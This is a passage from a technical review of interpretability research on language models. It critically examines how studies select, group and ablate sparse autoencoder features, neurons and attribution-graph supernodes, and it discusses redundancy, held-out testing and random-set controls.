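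Researchers also dispute whether such neurons store facts at all. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the credit method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and took the top 20 neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the facts were unrelated. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average and lowered it noticeably on only one prompt.

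Balogh concludes that these neurons route information instead of storing it. They push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", and removing them lets the model output the factual answer that attention heads have already brought to the last token. On this view, the neurons get credit for the answer because they strongly influence it, even though they don't contain it.

The objection is serious for the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but it doesn't refute the work on degenerate neurons. Balogh tested only that layer, left open whether the result applies to BERT, and did not test the groups that Chen and colleagues found. Suppressing all of those groups lowered the answer's probability, whereas zeroing Balogh's neurons usually raised it, so the two sets probably differ in function. However, a fall in probability doesn't show that a group stores the fact, because a group that only routes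 information could also be necessary for the answer. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to check whether suppressing the group damages unrelated facts equally.

### Relation-specific neurons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to a relation, such as "is the CEO of", rather than to a single fact. They studied 12 relations in Llama-2 7B and 13B. For each relation, they ranked the MLP neurons by how well their average output distinguished prompts with that relation from prompts with others, and selected the top 3,000, which is about 0.4% of the 835,584 candidates in the 7B model. They set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects had not appeared in the search.

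Zeroing neurons lowered accuracy for most relations, but reduced it to zero for only one, in the larger model. Accuracy fell further as more neurons were zeroed, at a rate that depended on the relation. In the 7B model, zeroing only 50 neurons cut accuracy on questions about which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%. With 50,000 neurons zeroed, the model still answered about 20% of questions about people's occupations correctly.

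To find out whether this growth came from the newly added neurons or from the whole set, Liu and colleagues took the 103 prompts that the 7B model still answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. They then zeroed only the next 2,000 neurons, leaving the top 1,000 intact. The model failed on just 25 of the prompts. It answered the other 78 correctly when either group was zeroed alone, but not when both were.

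Those 78 prompts behave like an OR gate in terms of right and wrong answers. The researchers call this a cumulative effect, which is a better description than redundancy because additive contributions would also explain it. If the right answer leads by 3 and each of the two sets of neurons contributes 2, ablating either set leaves a lead of 1, but ablating both puts the right answer 1 behind. The model answered all 103 chosen prompts correctly after the first ablation and incorrectly after the joint one, so none could have shown a negative interaction.

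Differences in the initial lead could also explain why some facts survived better than others. Liu and colleagues estimated how common each fact was in the training data by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer in Dolma, a public collection of text. In most relations, the facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons were more common than those that did not, but the difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model. If a fact appears more often in the training data, the model may give the right answer a larger lead, and could then lose more support for that answer before making a mistake.

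### Name features in GPT-2

A model can also keep answering correctly after an ablation because the ablated features supplied only part of the right answer's lead over the wrong one. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on the activations at the last token and found features that fired much more strongly when one particular name was the right answer.

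Before any ablation, GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on every test prompt, by 3.73 on average. Ablating one of the name features reduced this difference by about 0.7. With fifteen of them ablated at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it.

The 98% is compatible with purely additive features, so it doesn't establish redundancy. Each feature is selective for a name, and ablating a feature that isn't firing changes nothing. The fifteen losses of 0.7 would add up to 10.5, far more than the lead, only if all fifteen features were active on the same prompt. If the features are additive and only one is active on a typical prompt, ablating all fifteen would lower the lead by about 0.7. The average lead would fall to about 3.0, and the model would still usually choose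 the right name. To detect redundancy, a researcher would have to compare the joint and separate falls in the lead on each prompt, using features that are active there.

The remaining support for the right name must come from outside the fifteen features, which account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. Different features might have had a larger effect. Among the name features, the more selective ones tended to have weaker causal effects (correlation −0.56), so a union of the most selective features could leave out those that affect the answer most.

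## Choosing which features belong together

To build a union, a researcher first narrows thousands of active features to a list of candidates, then decides which candidates to pool. Mistakes in the first step are hard to notice because no later step examines the features left off the list. The Gemma 2 study draws its list from the five most active features on each token. Other methods start with the features that most influence the output, or with those that fire more on texts about the concept than on other texts.

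### Four reasons to pool features

A model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas might have three features that fire on "Dallas": one for places in Texas, one for local newspapers and one for cities in general. Another Texas feature might fire on the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

The Gemma 2 study pools features that activate together. In the Dallas example, this method would group the three features on "Dallas" and leave out the one on the last token. It needs only one prompt, but it would also group a Texas feature with a newspaper feature if both activated on the same word.

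Pooling by selectivity compares each feature's activation on texts about Texas with its activation on other texts. This finds both Texas features, wherever they fire. But it requires labelled texts, and a feature that reliably detects Texas may have little effect on the answer. Munigety's more selective name features tended to have weaker effects.

Ranking features by their individual causal effect is based on what the model uses, but it may favour the general city feature, which matters for any question about cities. It can also miss two Texas features that can substitute for each other.

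A researcher can also group features that have similar causes and effects within the model. The two Texas features would go together if both depend on the word "Dallas" and both raise the score of "Austin". The newspaper feature would be left out because it depends on the same word but raises the scores of different words. This method comes closest to grouping features by what they do, but it requires tracing the model's computation, and the result holds only for the prompts traced.

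### Adding features until a classifier stops improving

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, combine selectivity with a rule for how many features to include. The rule, which follows Chanin and colleagues' work on first letters, finds the main features for a letter such as S:

1. Collect the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters. Use 80% for training and keep 20% for testing.
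2. On the training tokens, find the single feature that best identifies words starting with S. This is the first member of the set.
3. Train a classifier on the best two features. If its F1 score is more than 0.03 higher than with one feature, add the second to the set.
4. Repeat with three features, then four, up to ten, each time adding the newest feature if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

Suppose classifiers with one, two, three and four features score 0.70, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.89. The gains are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.05, so the rule adds the second and fourth features to the set but not the third. But the four-feature classifier also used the third feature, so the gain of 0.05 may depend on a feature that the rule left out.

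The threshold keeps the set small but reduces its coverage. Five features that each add 0.02 to F1 would together add 0.10, but none would meet the threshold. Most of the dozens of absorbing features that Zhang and colleagues found for each letter would probably miss it for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption separately on the test tokens, by calculating how much of the model's "starts with S" direction comes from features outside the main set. They include several absorbing features in this calculation because they often found absorption spread over more than one.

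F1 measures how well features detect a concept, so a feature could raise F1 by 0.10 even if the model never uses that feature to spell.

### Attribution graphs and supernodes

To group features by their role in the model, researchers need a map of which features affect which. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw such a map for one prompt at a time. They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They also fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt and add back whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, so the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

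With these parts fixed, the direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths from $s$ to $t$. If $s$ has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, the edge has a strength of 2. The strengths of all the edges into $t$ add up to the input to its activation function. The resulting network is called an attribution graph, and it runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%, but hundreds of nodes can remain.

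Researchers group nodes by hand into supernodes. In one example, the model completes *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one supernode. A supernode is much like a union for a single prompt, except that its members share a role and need not fire together.

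Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts they fire in, the tokens they promote or their edges, depending on the mechanism they want to explain. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They also accept polysemantic features, including a "Michael Jordan" feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. This flexibility helps them build readable diagrams, but it also makes it difficult to say what would count as a wrong grouping.

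Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features on their decoder directions or on the graph's edges, but neither approach produced all the groupings they needed. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, their paper, presents one of three more recent attempts at automation.

### ADAG: clustering by causes and effects

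*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) gives a formula for how similar components' causes and effects are. It studies the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the method also applies to SAE features. The candidates are the neurons whose estimated contribution to the five highest logits is above 0.5% of the total.

For each neuron on each prompt, they compute an attribution profile of two vectors. One gives the amount that each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the amount that the neuron contributes to each likely next token. For two neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $a_c$ be the cosine similarity of their input vectors and $b_c$ that of their output vectors, with negative values set to zero. If $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts on which both neurons are candidates, their overall similarity is

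$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c+b_c}.$$

Each term is the harmonic mean of two similarities, so it is high only if both are high. If two neurons respond to the same words ($a_c = 0.9$) but have different effects ($b_c = 0.1$), their score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their effects are opposite, the score is 0. Spectral clustering then groups the neurons so that similarity is high within groups and low between them. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand, so ADAG does not determine how many parts a concept has.

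On questions about state capitals, the formula kept opposing neurons apart. With 64 clusters, 10.3% of the within-cluster neuron pairs from ordinary k-means had opposite effects on every output token, compared with 0.0% for ADAG. However, ADAG's clusters were not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 (1 means perfectly separated groups, and around 0 means overlapping ones).

Arora and colleagues also ablated the clusters one at a time. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as expected if the ablation removes the relation but keeps the state. Ablating "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Of the 25 clusters they tested on this prompt, 22 left "Austin" at 94% or more.

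The two large effects match the clusters' labels, but not every ablation had a large effect. On a question about Los Angeles, ablating the "Los Angeles California" cluster left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. Other clusters may carry the same information, and single-cluster ablations would not reveal this. Arora and colleagues did not compare their clusters with random groups of neurons of the same size.

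### Probe prompting: grouping by behaviour on related prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made that comparison. They first posted their method in November 2025, and the results come from their revision of June 2026. They used attribution graphs of Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder:

1. Keep the most influential features, up to 95% of the graph's total influence.
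2. Have a language model write four or five short probe prompts about the concepts in the original prompt.
3. Record where each feature fires on every probe.
4. Use fixed thresholds to give the feature one of four roles, such as detecting a particular word or promoting one as the next token.
5. Name the feature after the word it detects or promotes, and merge features with the same role and name into a supernode.

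The probes help with features that look ambiguous on one prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". On the probes it fired on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so it became part of the "Say (capital)" supernode.

To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the model named Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis. They compared this with two controls. For the first, they used random features, with the same number in each layer but none from relevant supernodes, and kept the best of three random sets for each swap. For the second, they ignored the labels and added features in descending order of influence on the output until their combined influence matched that of the labelled set. They tuned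 the amplification strength in all three conditions.

| Domain | Swaps | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly helped in the first three domains. For painters, the influence control covered only 56 swaps, and its difference from the labelled supernodes was not statistically significant. The random figure for capitals is also doubtful, because the study elsewhere reports 4.6% for single random sets before tuning. At that rate, the best of three sets must score between 4.6% and 13.8% before tuning, and it could reach 13.8% only if no two sets succeeded on the same swap.

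Random features were far better at removing the original answer than at producing a specific new one. They removed it in 83.4% of the state-capital tests, compared with 92.8% for the labelled supernodes, and in the other three domains they removed it more often than the labelled supernodes did. Losing the right answer under ablation is therefore a weak criterion for choosing features, because almost any sufficiently large disturbance will remove it, while producing a specific new answer requires features that represent that answer.

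### Annotation by language models

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features. The model first describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. It then proposes groups, called supernodes, for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. Features that don't fit any group stay ungrouped. Processing a graph costs between about 5 and 60 cents.

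Patel and colleagues measured how coherent the groups were on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a judge, also a language model, was given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. It was right 66.6% of the time for human groups, 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22.1% for random groups. This test favours the automatic method because that method forms its groups from the same kind of description. When the judge had to pick texts that activated a group's features, human and automatic groups scored almost the same, 81.8% and 81.7%.

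The method also found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, such as a "Texas" supernode for the Dallas question. It overlooked relevant features in two of the other three graphs, and pruning had removed them from the third. Suppressing the middle-step supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so they affect the model's answer as well as matching the expected label.

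Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along parallel paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. However, when Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 additions, only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after a visible token, such as a digit or the plus sign. The judge could still pick out the right feature 87% of the time, so a group can be coherent without explaining anything about how the model gets its answer. The annotator doesn't see the graph's edges or the features' layers and positions, and that omission probably matters more for addition than for capitals.

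### A redundant pair that ranking misses

None of these three methods searches for features that can replace one another, and ranking features by individual effect misses them. In an example with four candidate features, the right answer leads its closest rival by 4.5 logits. Features A and B can each supply 3 of these logits, but together they supply only 3. C adds 1 and D adds 0.5.

| Ablated features | Fall in the lead |
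|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 1 |
| D | 0.5 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1 |
| A and D, or B and D | 0.5 |
| C and D | 1.5 |

Ranking the features by individual effect puts C and D ahead of A and B, because the effect of A and B is overdetermined. A researcher choosing two features from this ranking would pick C and D, which together remove a third of the lead. Testing all six pairs shows that A and B together remove two thirds.

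The number of sets of size $k$ among $n$ candidates is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

A set of 100 candidates contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3.9 million sets of four. A 30-token prompt in the Gemma 2 study has up to 3,900 candidates before filtering, which form 7.6 million pairs and 9.9 billion triples. At 100 ablations per second, testing all the pairs would take 21 hours and testing all the triples would take about three years.

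Grouping features before the search greatly reduces the computation it needs. If a prompt yields ten components, there are only 45 pairs, and testing every possible union takes 1,023 ablations. This could feasibly be added to the Gemma 2 method.

Another shortcut is to ablate all the candidates and restore them one at a time. In the example, restoring either A or B alone brings back 3 logits, while C brings back 1 and D brings back 0.5. This takes only five runs and ranks the redundant pair highest. It misses features that work only together, but ordinary single ablations find those. A bigger problem is that ablating hundreds of features at once may damage the model so badly that restoring one has no visible effect.

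Researchers can also let training choose the whole set. One SAEBench test involves making a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still associates Paris with the French language. Karvonen and colleagues train a mask with a switch for every SAE feature. Each switch determines whether the feature's value on "Tokyo" replaces its value on "Paris". Training adjusts all the switches together and rewards making the intended change without causing others. It could therefore select two features that only have an effect together, without testing every pair. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, likewise treats finding a circuit as one optimisation problem.

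### When to stop adding members

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of features. In tests that remove concepts by ablation, Karvonen and colleagues try sets of 5 to 500 features and focus on sets of 20, which are small enough for a person to inspect. A fixed number makes SAEs easy to compare, but there is no reason why "love" and "Spanish" should need the same number of features.

Birardi and Paulo's results show that the number of features needed can vary widely. Amplifying about four features at a time from human-made supernodes redirected the model to Texas from 38 of the 49 other states. Automatic supernodes worked from 40 states, but with an average of 97 features amplified. For swaps to Facebook's founder, amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features did not work at any strength tested, while amplifying the full set of 67 did.

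A minimum gain, like SAEBench's 0.03, adapts to the concept but can stop too early. In the example with four features, a researcher who starts with C and D gains nothing by adding A or B alone, so the rule would stop with 3 of the 4.5 logits still in place. Testing a few pairs of the remaining candidates, or all of them at once, can catch this before the search ends. If ablating everything that remains still removes much of the answer's lead, the set probably lacks coverage.

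Adding members can also make a set worse. Birardi and Paulo divided the supernodes for each prompt into three fields (the input city, the intermediate state and the answer capital). Swapping the state and capital fields worked in 43.6% of cases, but adding the city field reduced this to 31.5%. For books, adding the character field to the book and author fields reduced success from 66.7% to 5.6%. These experiments amplified features as well as suppressing them, so ablation alone may be less sensitive to extra members. Still, researchers should measure unwanted changes as well as the intended one, and stop adding members when the next one would add more unwanted change than intended change.

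### Choosing on some prompts and testing on others

A set of features tends to look better on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones. Suppose seven versions of a union each succeed on 10% of prompts, by chance and independently of one another. If a researcher picks the best version for each prompt, the success rate rises to $1 - 0.9^7$, or about 52%, even though no version has improved.

Birardi and Paulo's state-capital results show how much such choices can matter. Their three fields allow seven combinations, and the reported success rate depends on how they choose among them:

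| Choice of fields | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| All three, always | 31.4% |
| The best combination for all swaps | 43.6% |
| The best combination for each swap | 69.8% |
| The best combination for each swap, with tuned strength | 72.8% |

The 72.8% measures how often at least one combination works, but not how often a researcher would succeed on a new swap without trying them all. Part of the rise from 43.6% to 69.8% may be real, because the same combination often worked for a given target state, whatever the original state. To measure that part, a researcher could choose a combination for each target state using half of the original states, then test it on the other half.

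Researchers can solve this problem by testing the union on held-out prompts, which play no role in choosing its members. For "love", a researcher could choose the union using Spanish and French prompts, fix its members, and then ablate it on German prompts with new wording. If the effect persists, the union is unlikely to consist of features for Spanish, French or the original sentence. If the effect disappears and the researcher revises the union, they need new prompts to test it, because the German ones have now influenced the choice. Karvonen and colleagues likewise train their mask on 7,000 examples and score it on 3,000 others.

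A broader check is to fix a method before applying it to new tasks. Birardi and Paulo developed their rules mainly on state capitals, then applied them unchanged to three other domains. Success varied widely, from 66.7% for books to 34.1% for companies and 6.7% for paintings, even with the best single combination for each domain.

Controls also need as many attempts as the method they are compared with. In an earlier run with Texas as the target, Birardi and Paulo applied their supernode labels to the control with the 200 most influential features and chose among the seven combinations. The control succeeded from 82% of states, as often as their own method. When they reran it as a single unlabelled set, it succeeded from 2%. They consider the rerun fairer because they wanted to test the labels, but it also removed the control's extra attempts. Shuffling the labels of the human-made supernodes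 kept all seven attempts and never succeeded, which is good evidence that labels matter, but those sets contained only three or four features on average. Dividing the 200 influential features into three random fields and trying all seven combinations would separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra attempts.

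## What ablating a union does to the model

If a union represents "love", ablating it should stop the model from translating "love" and leave its other abilities intact. Deng and colleagues ablated either the concept's set or the relation's set on a prompt and listed the five most likely next tokens. The table shows the top two for five of their prompts.

| Prompt | No ablation | Without the concept | Without the relation |
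|---|---|---|---|
| "love" in Spanish | *Amor* 41%, *amor* 19% | quotation mark 5.9%, *El* 4.9% | *Love* 42%, *love* 14% |
| "red" in German | *Rot* 51%, *rot* 28% | quotation mark 4.6%, *Sch* 2.8% | *red* 30%, *Red* 17% |
| "break" capitalised | *Break* 22%, *break* 13% | *Capital* 10%, *The* 7.6% | *break* 20%, *Break* 7.1% |
| past tense of "like" | *liked* 48%, *Liked* 34% | *was* 8.7%, *have* 7.6% | *like* 8.4%, *Past* 8.3% |
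| first letter of "break" | *B* 62%, *b* 17% | *T* 40%, *C* 11% | *K* 30%, *E* 14% |

### Removing a word or a language

Without the "love" union, the five most likely tokens on the Spanish prompt are a quotation mark, *El*, *La*, *Malo* ("bad") and *la*, none of which means love. On the French prompt the most likely token is *Le*, and on the German one it is *Du* ("you"), with *Die*, *das* and *Der* further down. The model no longer predicts the word for love but still answers in the right language, as expected if the union carries the concept and not the relation.

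Ablating the "love" union spreads the model's probability over many tokens rather than shifting it to another word. The top five tokens share only 21%, and most of them are articles. By contrast, when the researchers removed the China component, five other capitals shared 70% of the probability, led by Madrid at 39%. General damage to the model could produce much the same tokens as ablating the "love" union if it left the output language intact. Ablating the "dog" union on the "love" prompt would help test this. If *amor* remained the top token, the original loss would have to come from what the "love" union specifically contains.

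Removing the Spanish set makes the model repeat the English word, so the set matters for translating. But the prompt contains "love", and the model could copy it without representing its meaning. The German prompt for "red" gives better evidence that the meaning survives ablation. Without the German set, the model ranks *red* and *Red* highest, followed by *rojo*, *Rojo* and *rouge*, and these last three together get 14% of the probability. None of the three is in the prompt, so the model must still represent the meaning of "red" and be able to translate it. The German set seems to carry the choice of German rather than translation in general.

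These ablations do not always eliminate the correct answer. On the German prompt for "love", *Liebe* falls from 66% to 13% when the German set is removed, but remains the second most likely token. Removing the currency component lowers *Yuan* only from 80% to 59% on the China prompt and *Naira* from 93% to 62% on the Nigeria prompt, and both remain the most likely token. The currency component does not meet the standard of coverage, because other parts of the model can supply the currency without it.

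The study plots the KL divergence for each of the two "love" components separately but does not report it for both together, so their interaction is unknown. Each may compensate when the other is removed, their effects may add, or one component may account for nearly all of the combined effect.

### Removing a verb or its transformation

Removing the capitalisation set reverses the model's preference between *Break* and *break*. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the table is enough to calculate how far the preference moved:

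$$\ln\frac{22}{13} - \ln\frac{7.1}{20} \approx 1.56 .$$

For "like", the same calculation gives 1.71. The researchers built a separate set for each verb, yet the effects are similar, which is good evidence that both sets contain something to do with capital letters.

Removing the verb instead leaves *Capital*, *The*, *I* and *Yes* among the top tokens. Deng and colleagues describe these as other capitalised words, but most of them commonly begin an answer and would be capitalised anyway, so they are weak evidence that the model is still capitalising something.

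The results for the past tense are less clear. Without the set for "like", the top tokens include the past forms *was* and *had*, but also *have*. Without the past-tense set, *like* returns, closely followed by *Past*, *T* and *t*. On the same task with "break", the verb is not among the top tokens, which are *Past*, *T*, an opening bracket, *t* and *E*. The study's general observation that removing a relation makes the model repeat the input word therefore does not hold for "break". The past-tense set for "break" may also contain features for the verb, because the researchers took it from that prompt alone.

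With the first-letter set removed, the model answers the "break" prompt with *K*, *E*, *k*, *A* and *e*, which together get 68%. These are all letters in "break" other than the first. Deng and colleagues suggest that the set captures first letters specifically, or that the model also has a more general representation of letters that survives the ablation.

Besides the position, the set probably carries information about B, because the probability of *B* falls from 62% to at most 5.1%. If the set carried only the position, *B* should end up about as likely as the other letters in the word. The pattern is also weaker for "like", where *A* comes first at 13%, ahead of *I* at 6.8% and *E* at 4.6%.

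Removing the verb gives a clearer result. For "break", the model still outputs single letters, mostly *T*, *C*, *A* and *O*. For "like", it gives *E* 48%. *E* is the last letter of "like", so some trace of the verb may have survived, but *E* is also a common letter.

### Damage to other tasks

To measure specificity, Deng and colleagues ablated sets from one task and tested the model on questions from all three. When testing on the same task the set came from, they left out questions that overlapped with the ablated pair. The model's accuracy without ablation was 100% throughout.

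| Sets ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Ablating a country set makes the model fail about two of the 33 translations on average. Deng and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between information about countries and languages. They could test this by checking whether the errors cluster around Spain, France and Germany. They similarly attribute the 83% within translation to a few features that the three languages' sets share.

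Ablating the verb sets does much more harm. The model gets about eight fewer of the 30 country questions and twelve fewer of the 33 translations right, even though naming China's capital, for example, doesn't require the verb "hide". The sets may be too large, badly chosen, or full of features with general functions.

The size of a set could matter because the density limit applies to each feature, not to the set as a whole. If a set has 50 features that each fire independently on 1% of tokens, at least one of them fires on $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of tokens. Features in one component tend to fire together, which lowers the figure. The study describes the sets for the past tense, antonyms and first letters as relatively large.

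The choice of features is also a plausible cause of the damage. The verb sets are the only ones that the researchers didn't intersect across prompts, and the only ones that damage all three tasks. Since the tasks differ in other ways too, the researchers would have to intersect the verb sets and repeat the test to see whether the choice of features is responsible.

Finally, the model uses capital letters and verb endings in nearly everything it writes, so features for them could have general functions. Losing capital letters can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers ignored case when marking every task except capitalisation, so "beijing" would have counted as correct. When they steered verb relations, most failures were unintelligible or irrelevant. This also suggests general damage, though steering amplifies features as well as ablating them.

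An average accuracy of 73% doesn't show how widespread the damage is. Accuracy would average 72.5% if ablating the sets for 11 of the 40 verb pairs made the model fail every country question and ablating the other 29 did no harm. Results for each pair would show whether a few sets are responsible.

Accuracy also misses smaller changes. Removing the currency component lowers the model's confidence in *Yuan* but leaves it in first place, so a test that only counts right answers could show no damage. The model may have lost as much confidence on the tasks with perfect scores in the table. All three tasks also ask for short answers about a single word or country, which is a small part of what the model can do.

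Measuring the loss on running text, as Wong and colleagues did for their language features, shows more of what ablation does to the model. They suggest that removing two English features had so little effect because English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features. If so, ablating enough features to remove English would probably damage much else in the model.

### One feature against a component

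Deng and colleagues also tested whether steering with a group of features works better than steering with a single one. For each country and each kind of fact, they steered with only the feature whose ablation caused the highest KL divergence, instead of the whole component. Steering to another country worked in 83% of cases with the single feature and 96% with the component. Steering to another fact worked in 83% and 93% of cases, and steering to both at once worked in 75% and 90%.

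The paper concludes that the model represents concepts across populations of features. But it compares single components with unions only for country facts, where one component was enough, so the comparison does not test whether a union is better than one component. The paper gives no success rates for single components on the translations and verbs.

The component's advantage may also come from covering more layers. The China component spans nearly all layers, while a single feature acts in only one, and later layers can add information that the intervention missed. A fairer baseline would use the best China feature in every layer. The researchers also describe tuning the steering strength for components but mention no separate tuning for single features, which may need stronger amplification.

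Other evidence suggests that removing one feature often does little. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word and its variants. Ablating one of these features significantly lowered the word's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, but the effect was usually small. For ordinary nouns the average fall was 0.063, and only 13% of the features changed the logit by more than 0.1. The average fall was larger for numbers, at 0.52.

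The result also depended on the family of SAEs. With LlamaScope features, the word returned to within twice its previous rank 96–98% of the time, so the model could easily do without the feature. Features from Gemma Scope, the family used in the Gemma 2 study, were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues traced this difference to how developers train the SAEs, since neither model size nor the activation function explained it. Whether a union is necessary may therefore depend on which family of SAEs is used.

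For "love", four ablations would show whether the union is more useful than a single component: each component alone, both together, and the stronger component plus as many random features as the weaker one contains. Ablating both together would need to have a larger effect than each of the other three ablations.

Even then, the result would be about the group as a whole. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, classifies the Gemma 2 study as evidence about group effects. To show that the features form a circuit, in which earlier features drive later ones, researchers would need to run separate tests of the links between them.

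### Random sets of the same size

Removing more features tends to do more damage whatever they represent, so a joint ablation should be compared with ablating random sets of the same size. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues made this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), using SAEs for the output of layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B. In one task, each prompt gives arbitrary rules, for example that "produce" and "smell" together stand for "find". The model must then spot the pair in a new list of words and give its label.

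The researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, with a further rule to ensure this held across different prompts. In a Top-K SAE, nine features passed. Zeroing all nine at the last token cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. For comparison, they drew 20 random sets of nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire. Ablating these sets left an average accuracy of 93.6% (standard deviation 4.0 percentage points).

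The ablation is strong evidence that the nine features matter for the task. The researchers chose the features by activation rather than by effect, so ablating them was an independent test. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back after each ablation, which the Gemma 2 study did not do. Ablating the selected features did more damage than ablating random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but sometimes only slightly more. For example, on a copying task with a ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected features and 98.3% after ablating random ones.

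The control rules out size and activity as explanations, but it doesn't show that the nine features are specific to this task. The copying task had five selected features in the same SAE, and the overlap between the two sets, measured as shared features divided by all features in either, was 0.40, or four features out of ten. Ablating the nine therefore also removes four of the five copying features. Hoang and colleagues add that a large joint effect does not mean that each feature is necessary on its own.

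They also found that the effect of removing a feature can change from prompt to prompt. For each feature, they recorded the change in all the logits on many prompts, then averaged the cosine similarity between these changes over pairs of prompts. If removing a feature moves the logits in one direction on two prompts and in a perpendicular direction on two others, two of the six pairs of prompts have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so the average is 0.33. Few features had the same effect on every prompt. Removing features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often moved the logits in only a few directions, while removing features for operations such as copying moved them in widely scattered directions.

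If ablating a relation's set of components affects different tokens on different prompts, the set may still represent the relation. Ablating the set for Spanish, for example, should lower the logit of *amor* on one prompt and of *rojo* on another. Researchers therefore have to judge this set by whether the model stops producing Spanish, rather than by whether the same tokens always lose probability.

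An ablation control needs more than one random set. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a study of attention heads, ablating the selected heads lowered a Pythia model's accuracy on one task by 38 percentage points. Ablating each of ten random sets, with the same number of heads in the same layers, changed accuracy by an average of −21 points, with results ranging from −73 to +1. A single random set could therefore have made the selected heads look either highly specific or less important than random heads.

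The results of an ablation can also depend on the value that replaces an activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's components, and repeats its main experiments with average activations instead. The choice of zero is less of a problem for the features in the Gemma 2 study. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens is at zero on the other 99%, so its average is close to zero. But zeroing dozens of features at once can produce a combination that never occurs naturally, such as a word that activates none of the features for words.

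Researchers can also run the opposite test and keep only the selected features. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, keeping only a selected set recovered 1.05 times the original probability of the answer on average. Random sets of the same size, drawn from the features active at the answer, recovered 0.45, so a union that recovered half the probability in this study would be only slightly better than a random set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends testing necessity, sufficiency and specificity separately. The Gemma 2 study has no test of whether the "love" union is sufficient on its own.

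### Three conditions for a specific effect

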